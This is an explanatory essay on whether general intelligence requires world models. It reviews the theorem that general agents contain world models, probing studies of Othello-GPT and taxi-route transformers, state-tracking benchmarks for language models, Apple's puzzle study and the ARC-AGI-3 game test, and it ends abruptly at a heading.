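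In most real situations an action can have several outcomes, so Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the transition rule as a probability, p(s′ | s, a, e), where e is the environment, such as a particular kitchen. The agent also sees only part of the state and has to infer the full state from its history of observations and actions. Zhu contrasts the world model with a policy, π(a | h, g), which goes directly from the history h and the goal g to an action. The policy formula contains no transition rule, so anyone who claims that world models are necessary has to explain why a good enough policy could not work without one.

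### The modern versions of the claim

LeCun's proposed design for intelligent machines follows the planning algorithm closely. In slides from a colloquium, LeCun (2022) describes a perception module that estimates the state, a world model that predicts future states, a cost module that computes "discomfort", and an actor that searches for the best sequence of actions. In later lecture slides, LeCun (2026) describes planning as a search for actions that accomplish a task, using a world model to predict their consequences. By this definition, a system must be able to predict the consequences of its actions in order to plan. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence* reports that he thinks language models cannot plan, and that he called training them to predict the next word "kind of a hack".

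A system that cannot predict cannot plan, almost by definition. The claim that intelligent behaviour requires this kind of planning needs more defence, and LeCun does not think it always does. According to VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines*, his design has a fast mode that links perception directly to action and a slower, deliberate mode that uses the world model. An experienced driver, for example, brakes without imagining the alternatives. The slower mode matters when no reflex fits the situation, so LeCun's argument is strongest for unfamiliar problems.

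Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, go further and define generality as the ability to build a model of any new domain and then plan with it. On this view, an animal learns whether a new fruit is good by eating it, whereas a person who hears the rules of an unfamiliar board game can picture the board and work out a sensible opening before playing. These researchers think a system either has this ability or lacks it entirely, just as a system either is or isn't Turing complete, meaning able to carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory.

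The comparison is weaker than it looks. Ordinary computers have been Turing-complete for decades, aside from their finite memory, and programmers have combined them with planning algorithms in many ways without producing general intelligence. The hard part is evidently finding a useful model with limited time, memory and experience, rather than being able to represent any domain in principle, and a system can be better or worse at finding one. Steady improvement can also look like a threshold. For example, as r rises steadily, the sum 1 + r + r² + … equals 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9, and it grows without limit when r reaches 1. General intelligence could therefore require models of new domains even if the ability to form them is not all or nothing. Whether it is all or nothing matters mainly for estimating the distance left.

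### A theorem about general agents

The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 was an early attempt to prove that world models are necessary. It is supposed to show that anything able to control a system must in some sense be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the theorem shows only that a certain kind of controller must always respond to the same state in the same way. A controller that took the same action in every state would meet this condition without modelling anything.

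Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, prove a more convincing result. They make three main assumptions:

- **Environment.** It has finitely many states and at least two actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities stay the same over time. The agent sees the whole state.
- **Goals.** A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as eventually reaching one state and then being in another on the next step. It can also offer a choice between several such sequences. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals in any one sequence.
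- **Competence.** For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. The number δ is its failure rate.

One example is a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A competent robot has to judge which is more likely to succeed. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent learned or what is inside it, except that it always responds the same way to the same history and goal.

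Under these assumptions, an observer can work out how the environment behaves just by giving the agent different goals and watching which actions it chooses. For any action a and states s and s′, let P be the true probability that a leads from s to s′. The observer's estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by estimating probabilities from an agent's choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. Before pushing it ten times, the robot must press a red button, which means it succeeds if the door opens at most r times, or a blue button, which means it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. When r is 6, blue is the better choice, with a 65% chance of success. When r is 7, red is better, with a 62% chance. A perfectly competent robot therefore switches from blue to red as r goes from 6 to 7, and an observer who sees the switch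 can infer that a push opens the door roughly 65 to 74% of the time. More pushes narrow this range, while a less competent robot widens it because it may switch too early or too late.

For an outcome with a true probability of 50%, the formula gives these limits on the error, in percentage points:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ = 0.1 | Failure rate δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 23.6 | 70.7 |
| 101 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
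| 1,001 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| 10,001 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

The top right figure is useless, because an estimate of a 50% probability can't be wrong by more than 50 points. Further down, the limit on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goal, so goals about a hundred times as deep make the limit ten times as tight. Raising the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.9 only triples the limit. An agent with just a tenth of the best possible chance of success on very deep goals must therefore still have learned a good deal about its environment. For nearly perfect agents, the error falls faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n.

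Rare events are an exception. If an event happens once in a thousand tries, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 could be wrong about its probability by 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the true value. The theorem therefore allows a competent agent to know nothing about unlikely accidents.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents they had trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the competence assumption. The observer's estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved at about the rate the formula suggests as agents became able to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny.

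The result does not extend to agents whose goals end after one step. Setting n = 1 makes the denominator zero, and a second theorem shows that a better proof would not extend the result to these agents. An agent that only has to reach a state on the next step needs to know which action gives the best chance, but not how good that chance is. It would choose the same action whether the probabilities were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%, so its choices don't indicate which case it faces. In the block world, with all three blocks on the table, such an agent could use a list of responses such as "if the goal is A on B, move A onto B". An agent needs a model when it must compare uncertain plans of several steps.

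### How far the theorem supports the claim

The theorem supports the claim that general intelligence needs a simulated world in the limited sense that an agent able to pursue many long goals must have learned how its environment changes. It does not show that the agent runs a simulation. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would also meet the theorem's assumptions, and it would contain a world model only in the sense that an observer could extract one. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

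The theorem can also be used against the sceptics. Anyone who accepts that a system succeeds at a wide range of long goals must also accept that it contains a world model. The proof requires competence on only n fairly simple goals, far fewer than all the goals of that depth. Training on simple tasks could therefore produce a world model that nobody designed, contrary to what the sceptics assume. But the theorem does not guarantee that any particular kind of training produces that competence.

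*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. It covers agents that choose partly at random and agents that see only part of the state, provided the failure rate is below one half. Without this limit, an agent could toss a coin between the two options every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals, each offering a choice between only two sequences, are enough for agents that do not choose at random.

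Oddly, the theorem's extension to partly hidden states implies that a competent agent must know the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it and it can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that the best way to pursue the goals in his proof is to pick one option at the start and then move at random. Because the goals have no deadline, random movement eventually brings the agent to the right place, so the only skill it needs is judging which option is more likely to succeed. If the goals referred to what the agent sees instead of the true state, it might not need to know the hidden world. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false. The goals in the proof therefore test whether an agent knows the odds more than whether it can find its way through a complicated world, which is the ability the sceptics have in mind.

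### Brooks's objection

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the premise in "Intelligence without representation" (1991), where he argued that the world is its own best model. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, he thought all intelligent behaviour could arise from a loop between perception and action, without any explicit representation of the world. For example, a robot that turns whenever it bumps into something can cross a cluttered room without a map, even after the furniture has been moved.

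A robot without a planner could move a block, look at the result and try again until A was on B. Failed attempts would do little harm, because the robot can undo every move, but the engineers of Craik's bridge cannot undo a collapse under a train. Brooks's approach suits situations where trying things is easy and mistakes are reversible, and planning is more useful when these conditions don't hold. Much intellectual work allows trial and error, since a programmer can run a program and see whether it fails. Planning matters more in surgery or a rocket launch, where mistakes are hard to reverse.

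The theorem does not refute Brooks, though Richens and colleagues conclude that no model-free path leads to general agents. Brooks objected to explicit representations, and the theorem allows the model to be implicit in the policy. It also requires the agent to do well on each goal without a period of practice. Richens and colleagues suggest that a living creature might face this demand when a failed first attempt could kill it. An agent that can practise until it succeeds does not need to do well at the start. The theorem does show that even a purely reactive agent must contain a great deal of information about its environment if it succeeds at enough long goals.

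A comment under the LessWrong post *Clarifying the agent-like structure problem* gives a more extreme case. A black hole steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states without a world model or planning, so steering alone does not require a model. But competence in the theorem means achieving a different result for each goal, and a black hole produces only one kind of result.

*Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares systems that plan with a separate world model with systems that learn a policy directly from rewards. A learned policy takes less computation to run, because most of the computation happens during training. But a policy that is ideal for one reward may do badly when the reward changes, while a planner can keep its world model and search for a new plan. Engineers who care about efficiency will often prefer the learned policy,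 so the success of systems without a separate planner does not show that planning is useless for general intelligence.

### Simulating one world is not enough

Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could hold a typed conversation about a simulated table of coloured blocks. If someone asked it to pick up a block with something on top, it cleared the block first, and it could later explain why. It kept track of the state of the table, worked out what each action would change and chose its actions accordingly. By the definitions used here, SHRDLU simulated a world, but no one would call it generally intelligent. Winograd had written the rules of the block world by hand, and the program could do nothing outside that world.

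DeepMind's MuZero can learn to play a game without being given the rules. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it reached superhuman performance in several difficult domains, including Go and Atari video games, by learning a model that predicts only the quantities relevant to planning. MuZero then searches through possible futures inside that model. But DeepMind trained a separate version for each game, so a version that had mastered Go could not use its model to plan in another game.

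Both programs show that a system can have an excellent model of one domain without being general. The premise is more plausible if it refers to the ability to build a usable model of a new domain. On that reading, a good score in one simulated world is weak evidence of progress, which is better measured by how quickly and reliably a system copes with an unfamiliar one.

The main theorem covers only part of this ability, because it deals with new goals in one environment. Richens and colleagues compare it with an earlier result by two of them about agents that adapt to changes in the environment itself. Such agents also need to know what causes what. A barometer's reading and the air pressure normally move together, so an agent that faces only normal conditions can use either to predict the other. If someone breaks the barometer, only an agent that knows the pressure causes the reading will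 realise that the weather has not changed.

### Where the world model is kept

The statement that current programs cannot simulate a world is ambiguous, because a system can keep its transition rule in different places.

| Kind of world model | Where the transition rule is | Example | What a sceptic has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simulator | In a separate component that the system runs forward | SHRDLU's block world; MuZero's learned model | That general intelligence needs such a component |
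| Simulator written as code | In a program that the system writes for the task and runs outside its network | A simulator of a game written from its rulebook | That the system cannot write correct simulators for new domains, or that using them should not count |
| Implicit model | In the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output | An agent whose behaviour reveals how its environment works | That the network fails to represent the state or loses track of it |

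If "simulate" means using an explicit simulator, sceptics are right that a plain language model does not simulate the world, because its design has no separate component for the transition rule. But the theorem allows an agent to hold the same information without such a component, so sceptics still have to explain why that would not be enough for general intelligence.

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, offer some evidence that an explicit simulator helps. They invented a game called FLUX, described entirely in ordinary language, and turned its rules into a simulator. Agents they trained in the simulator won about 79% of their games, while language models that worked only from text won about 11%, made invalid moves and lost track of the state. The comparison was uneven, though, because the trained agents had practised in the simulator and could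 see the exact state. The result shows how much a simulator helps in one small game, but not how well a language model could play if it wrote and used the simulator itself.

A language model that writes and runs its own simulator has an explicit world model, though one outside its network. Whether this counts depends on whether we judge the network alone or the whole system, including its harness. Craik would probably have counted it, since he treated paper and calculating machines as aids to thought. But this approach only works when someone can write down the rules, which is easy for a board game and much harder for the behavior of a nervous horse or a crumpled shirt.

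The dispute about an implicit model is harder to settle by argument. Text describes many actions and their results, and Zhu observes that predicting the next piece of text can train a network in several skills at once. To continue "she let go of the glass and it", a model has to predict a consequence. To continue "she wanted to reach the shelf, so she", it has to choose an action. Alaswad and colleagues accept that language models represent some facts about states internally, but argue that the training objective does not force those representations to stay consistent as the situation changes. They also argue that text alone may not determine the state, because different states can produce the same description. These are reasons to expect an unreliable model, but they do not rule out a good one, which researchers can test for by examining the network's activations.

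## Look for world state inside language models

The second half of the sceptical argument is that current programs cannot simulate a world. Zidan and colleagues make the milder claim that language models "generally lack persistent world-state representations", but they don't test it in their survey. Other researchers have tested it by reading a network's activations, disturbing a model to see whether it recovers, or describing a series of changes and asking the model for the result.

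### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, which a list of past moves does not directly show.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on such lists. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Their network, Othello-GPT, had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square where a player can move. They never gave it the rules or a board. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared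 with 93% before training. Memorizing whole games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers cut a quarter of all possible games from the training data by removing one of the four opening moves.

To test whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a separate classifier that uses the network's activations to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. A probe can be accurate even when the network doesn't track the board, because the probe itself might reconstruct the board from traces of the moves in the activations. To check for this, they trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, and it misclassified about 26% of squares.

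A network could still contain this information without using it. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the activations until the probe read a slightly different board, for example with one disc flipped from white to black. If the altered board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most likely moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Over 1,000 cases, the network made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, using boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors. Those boards could not have appeared in training, so the network seems to calculate legal moves from whatever board its activations represent. The researchers had to repeat each edit over five layers, because later layers partly restored the true board from the record of moves.

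The successful probe was itself a small neural network, so it could have computed part of the board state instead of just reading it from the model's activations. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed this doubt by showing that a much simpler linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, also recovers the board if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". Simple vector arithmetic on the activations then changes the predicted moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without labelled examples.

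Evidence from models trained on ordinary text is weaker. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of Llama 2 in which probes recovered the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events. These facts don't change when someone acts, so storing them is easier than keeping a state up to date. Othello-GPT tracks a changing state, which refutes the claim that a model can never learn to do so by predicting the next item in a sequence. But it was trained on 20 million examples of a single game that lasts at most 60 moves.

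### A taxi that takes a wrong turn

A network can predict legal moves well while representing almost nothing about the state of the game. Suppose two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to argue that researchers should test models further than one move ahead.

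Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, over a network of 4,580 intersections. The training data gave each ride's starting point, destination and list of compass directions, but no map. One model was trained on the shortest route for each ride and another on random drives. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places, and a probe could usually read the taxi's current intersection from the model's activations.

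Vafa and colleagues then added two harder tests. Two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination leave the taxi in the same state, so both should allow the same continuations. The first test scored how well each model treated such routes alike. In the second, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one, with a fixed probability at every step, and the model had to find another route.

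| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random drives |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Score for treating routes to the same state alike | 10% | 50% |
| Valid routes with no forced turns | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a 1% chance of a forced turn at each step | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
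| Valid routes with a 50% chance | 0% | 97% |

The fall from 99% to 69% suggests that a single unexpected turn was usually enough to ruin a route. The shortest routes in the training data average a little under 40 turns, so if 1% of turns were forced, only about a third of rides would have included one, and roughly that many failed. The theorem about general agents would not show that this model has a world model, because it applies only to agents that are competent after any history, including one they did not choose.

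The right-hand column is evidence against a general "cannot". The model trained on random drives was a bigger network of the same kind, with far more data, and it recovered from nearly every disturbance, perhaps because its training data was full of odd turns. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games coped with forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed at once. However, even the better taxi model's routes implied an inaccurate map of Manhattan. When the researchers reconstructed it, they found streets pointing in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers.

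Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, and scored only 21% for treating the two sets alike. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the score is out of date, but the method would work on any later model.

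### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that its orbit was an ellipse. Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipse and much else besides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, wanted to know whether a transformer that predicts orbits makes the same advance. They trained one on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems, and its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction captures, and 1 is perfect.)

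They then trained the model a little further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet. A model that already worked with masses, distances and velocities should have needed few examples, since force is a simple function of them, but this model's force predictions were poor. They ran software that searches for a formula to fit the predictions, and it found a different law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these laws, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and did not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that was given the true state.

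Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to choices in the model's design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started out treating neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols. It never fully learned which bins lay next to each other, and without accurate positions it could not work out distances or gravity. Liu and colleagues gave a transformer plain coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that it would learn to recover from small errors. What it learned then depended on how much of the past it could see:

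- With the last 100 positions, its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force only roughly (about 0.9).
- With the last two positions, they encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse only roughly. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because together they give the planet's velocity.

The model that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions. Fitting ellipses was a sensible solution to its task, in which nothing ever pushes a planet off its orbit. If a passing star did, the planet's old positions would no longer lie on its new ellipse, and knowing the force would matter. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian model would handle such unfamiliar cases.

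The ellipse-fitter hardly counts as a world model, since its data contained no actions. The shortest-route taxi model's data had a similar gap, since it contained no mistakes. Both models learned as much of the state as the training task made useful. Vafa and colleagues saw this in Othello too. When a network trained on the game reconstructed a board incorrectly, that board often allowed the same legal moves as the right one. This is compatible with the probe results, because a network can use a board to predict moves and still not use it when learning a new task.

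### Asking for the state directly

Large language models learn from a far wider range of text than these small networks, so it makes sense to question them in words. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) uses three simple tasks. In the first, three people stand in a line and swap places. In the second, one person holds an apple, another holds a banana and a third holds nothing, and they swap what they hold. In the third, five switches control the lights in three rooms. Each problem gives the starting state, up to ten changes and a question about the final state. The researchers ran 50 sequences per experiment.

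All but one of the models answered nearly perfectly when nothing changed, so they generally understood the questions. GPT-3.5 fell to about the level of guessing after two or three changes. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored between 90% and 100% at every length on all three tasks. Llama 3 70B scored in between, and did much better when told to write out its reasoning. After three swaps of the apple and banana, it was right 38% of the time without that instruction and 86% with it. After ten swaps, the figures were 24% and 62%. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

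GPT-4o seemed not to need such instructions, but it mostly reasoned in writing anyway. Its answers got longer as the number of changes increased, with a correlation of 0.85 when the prompt didn't request reasoning and 0.91 when it did. The results are therefore weak evidence of what GPT-4o can track without writing out its reasoning.

Models also did better when the changes were worded as people in the line moving a stated number of places than when they were worded as swaps. For stated moves, a model can add up each person's moves separately and in any order, without tracking the whole line. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that a model followed the state through every step.

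### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

Writing steps down should help for a mathematical reason. Suppose five cups in a row cover balls A to E, and someone makes four swaps.

| Positions swapped | Balls from left to right |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

Ball A ends up in position 4. Updating the row after every swap takes four steps for four swaps and a thousand for a thousand. A transformer that answers immediately can't add steps as the problem gets longer, because the number of operations it performs in sequence depends on its number of layers, which is fixed.

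It can save time by combining swaps. The first two together send whatever is in position 1 to position 3, and the last two send whatever is in position 3 to position 4. Both pairs can be worked out at the same time, so combining the results moves ball A from 1 to 4 in two rounds instead of four. Each round halves the list, so a thousand swaps need about ten rounds and a million need about twenty. The number of rounds grows very slowly, but a long enough list still needs more than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform.

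Rezaee and colleagues credit the formal result to William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. In one pass, a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of constant depth can compute. Following arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no such transformer can follow five cups through sequences of every length in one pass.

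People sometimes overstate how much the limit bears on everyday failures. It does not apply to three or four cups, because their rearrangements have a simpler mathematical structure. It also does not rule out any particular number of swaps, since a deep enough network can handle a thousand. GPT-3.5 lost track of three people after three swaps because it had not learned a procedure that its design allowed.

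A language model can get past this limit by writing out its steps. Each time it writes a piece of text, it reads the text back and runs through all its layers again, so a thousand written steps give it at least a thousand passes. In the cup game, each pass then only has to apply one swap to the latest row. Rezaee and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that transformers with enough written steps can solve problems whose steps have to be done in order. The proof shows that suitable settings exist for the network, but training still has to find them.

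Computer programs are a natural source of written states because they change their variables line by line, and running them gives the right answer automatically. In CRUXEval, a 2024 benchmark of 800 short Python functions, GPT-4 predicted the output correctly 81% of the time when it reasoned in writing. Meta trained its Code World Model, a 2025 language model with 32 billion parameters, partly on records of running programs. These records list the values of the variables after each line, so the model learned to predict how each line changes the state.

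The Code World Model weakens the argument by Alaswad and colleagues about the training objective, because engineers can add training on consistent states without replacing the transformer. However, this training needs a source of correct states, which a Python interpreter provides for code but nobody has for situations like office politics.

### How small errors add up

Errors build up in state tracking as they do in long plans. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent and permanent, half of all runs will have failed by step n, where pⁿ = 0.5. Solving for n gives

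n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows about ten times as many steps.

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could predict the complete state of a text adventure game after an action. When the state changed in a non-trivial way, GPT-4 was right at most 59.9% of the time. At that accuracy, the formula gives a simulation only a 0.6% chance of being right after ten such changes.

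A perfect score on a short test doesn't establish that a model will be reliable over longer runs. If a model answers all 50 of Rezaee and colleagues' ten-step questions correctly, its true accuracy on them could still be as low as 94% by the usual statistical standard. By the formula, a model with that accuracy would go wrong in half its runs within about 115 steps.

Alaswad and colleagues use the same formula to argue that language models must drift off course in long tasks, because each piece of text builds on earlier mistakes. Their argument is weak where it assumes that errors are permanent. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. The chance of avoiding a lasting error then falls to 50% after 693 steps instead of 69. But one mistake can also make the next more likely, which would shorten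 the run.

Their own game, FLUX, also showed failures that had little to do with memory. Players double or halve the numbers in a row, and one side loses if the total passes 20. The language models kept doubling large numbers as the total approached the limit, even though the researchers showed them the current state of the row on every turn. All three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were old by the time the results came out in May 2026.

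### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence for a hard limit is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They gave four kinds of puzzle to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought, and gradually made each puzzle larger. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero, and as the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning instead of more. Many readers took this as proof that the models did not really reason.

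One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the work. The models had to list every move, and one illegal move meant failure. The error formula gives these chances of success:

| Accuracy per move | 5 discs (31 moves) | 7 discs (127 moves) | 8 discs (255 moves) | 10 discs (1,023 moves) |
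|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 28% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 88% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, adding five discs cuts its success rate from 73% to almost zero. This looks like a collapse on a graph, although the model is exactly as good at each move as before. The formula may also explain why the models did no better when the prompt contained the solution method, which surprised many people. Knowing the method doesn't help much if the errors come from carrying it out.

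The formula does not explain two findings, which are better evidence of a weakness in reasoning than the collapse itself. In a river-crossing puzzle, one model went wrong after about four moves, though it could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Its accuracy per move was evidently much lower on the less familiar puzzle, where it also had to search for a solution instead of following a known recipe. The models also wrote less as the puzzles became harder, which a steady error rate does not explain.

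Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed a language model as co-author. He pointed out that the study had marked models down for failing river crossings that no one could solve, which is a serious error in that part of the study. He also argued that models ran out of room to write their answers, and that they did well on the Tower of Hanoi when he asked for a program instead of a list of moves.

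The argument that the models lacked room to write their answers works only for the largest puzzles. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of text). If a move takes ten tokens, ten discs need about 10,000 tokens, which fits, but fifteen need more than 300,000. A short recursive solution appears in many textbooks, so a model can write the program from memory without tracking any discs. The program does solve the puzzle, and a person would get credit for writing it, but it doesn't show whether the model can carry out a long procedure itself, which is what Apple was testing. Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

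### Mazes in 2026

The models in Apple's study date from early 2025 or before. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) tested newer ones in small mazes whose state is partly hidden. The player has to find a key, a treasure chest and the exit, and learns about the maze only from messages, such as a report that a wall blocks the way. In harder mazes, rivers carry the player downstream in an unknown direction and pits teleport the player to other pits. The record of moves and messages stays in the prompt, but the model has to work out the map and its own position.

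On 5×4 mazes with rivers and pits, a program that moved at random succeeded within 200 steps in about 3% of attempts. Four lightweight models did no better, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about 40%. Potapov then told the models to write themselves a note before each move about what they had explored and what they planned. GPT-5.5's success rate rose to 60% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's to 70%, but the lightweight models did not improve.

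Potapov infers that the models had not been building this information internally, even though it followed from the record they could see. That goes a little too far, because a model with no information about its position should do about as well as random movement, and the two stronger models did ten times better than that even without notes. Writing a note also gives a model extra passes through its layers, so the gain from notes may come from more computation as well as better memory. Each figure comes from only a few runs, and a model can fail a maze by exploring badly even when its map is right.

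Potapov also describes the results as far below human level, but he did not measure human performance on these mazes, and he accepts that people need pencil and paper for all but fairly simple ones. Still, solving 60 to 70% of small mazes, with notes and a generous number of steps, is a poor result for models that were near the frontier in mid-2026.

### "Cannot" or "does so unreliably"

Sceptics have to show that language models cannot track world state before they can argue that this makes other progress irrelevant, and the evidence doesn't support that claim. Othello-GPT represents a changing state and uses it, the taxi model trained on random drives recovers from disturbances, and GPT-4o followed ten changes with few mistakes. The mathematical limit applies only to a transformer that has to answer at once about a long enough sequence, which reasoning models don't have to do.

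The weaker premise, "does so unreliably", still stands and is a serious objection. A system that gets 99% of steps right and never repairs its mistakes has less than a 1% chance of finishing a 500-step job correctly. But unreliability can shrink with better training, written notes and error checking, as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. A sceptic who relies on this premise has to show that the error rate will stop falling before it is low enough for general work. Such a barrier is most likely to appear in situations the training data did not prepare a model for, which is where the taxi model trained on shortest routes failed.

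## Test systems in unfamiliar games

The taxi and Othello networks each learned one world from millions of examples. The sceptical claim is about worlds a system has never encountered, and the closest available test is a new game without instructions. The player has to discover the rules by trying things, guess the goal, build a model of how the game responds, and use it to plan. A program that can only reuse patterns from its training should get stuck early, however well it does in exams. Every leading model got stuck on the best-known test of this kind when it came out in March 2026.

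### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of 135 small video games, from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded. The accompanying paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the first two ARC tests, solvers saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turned one grid into the other. They were given all the information they needed, whereas players in ARC-AGI-3 have to find it themselves.

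On each turn the player sees a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action. A game uses some combination of five keys, an undo key and clicks on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The player knows which actions are available but has to work out what they do and what the goal is. The designers rely only on knowledge they expect everyone to have: objects persist and collide, one shape can be inside another, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

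Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. To rule out winning by luck, the designers ran random play for up to a million steps and rejected games in which it beat any level after the tutorial. They also compared games with each other. If one program could solve two games and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar.

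Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses 55 others, the semi-private set, to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its own competition. The private games are harder and were designed to share few mechanics with the public ones.

### A game about paint

One public game, cd82, shows a container and, in the top left corner, a pattern. One key turns the container and another dips it in paint. The direction the container faces determines which side gets painted, and the player wins by turning and dipping it to recreate the pattern. In the terms of the planning algorithm, the player has to work out the state (the container's position and colours), the transition rule (what turning and dipping do) and the value (high when the colours match the pattern).

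Eight of the 11 people who tried the game cd82 finished all six levels. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, describes how two leading models failed. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the container's rotation by its fourth action and the paint by its sixth, but never connected either with the pattern, and scored zero. GPT-5.5 mistook the game for a sand simulation or Flood-It, a colour-filling puzzle. ARC Prize calls Opus's failure in cd82 "true local effect, false world model", and this was the most common type of failure across 160 recordings of the two models.

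A model could also clear a level while misunderstanding the game. In a game called ka59, Opus cleared the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, and it never recovered from the mistaken theory.

### What the score means

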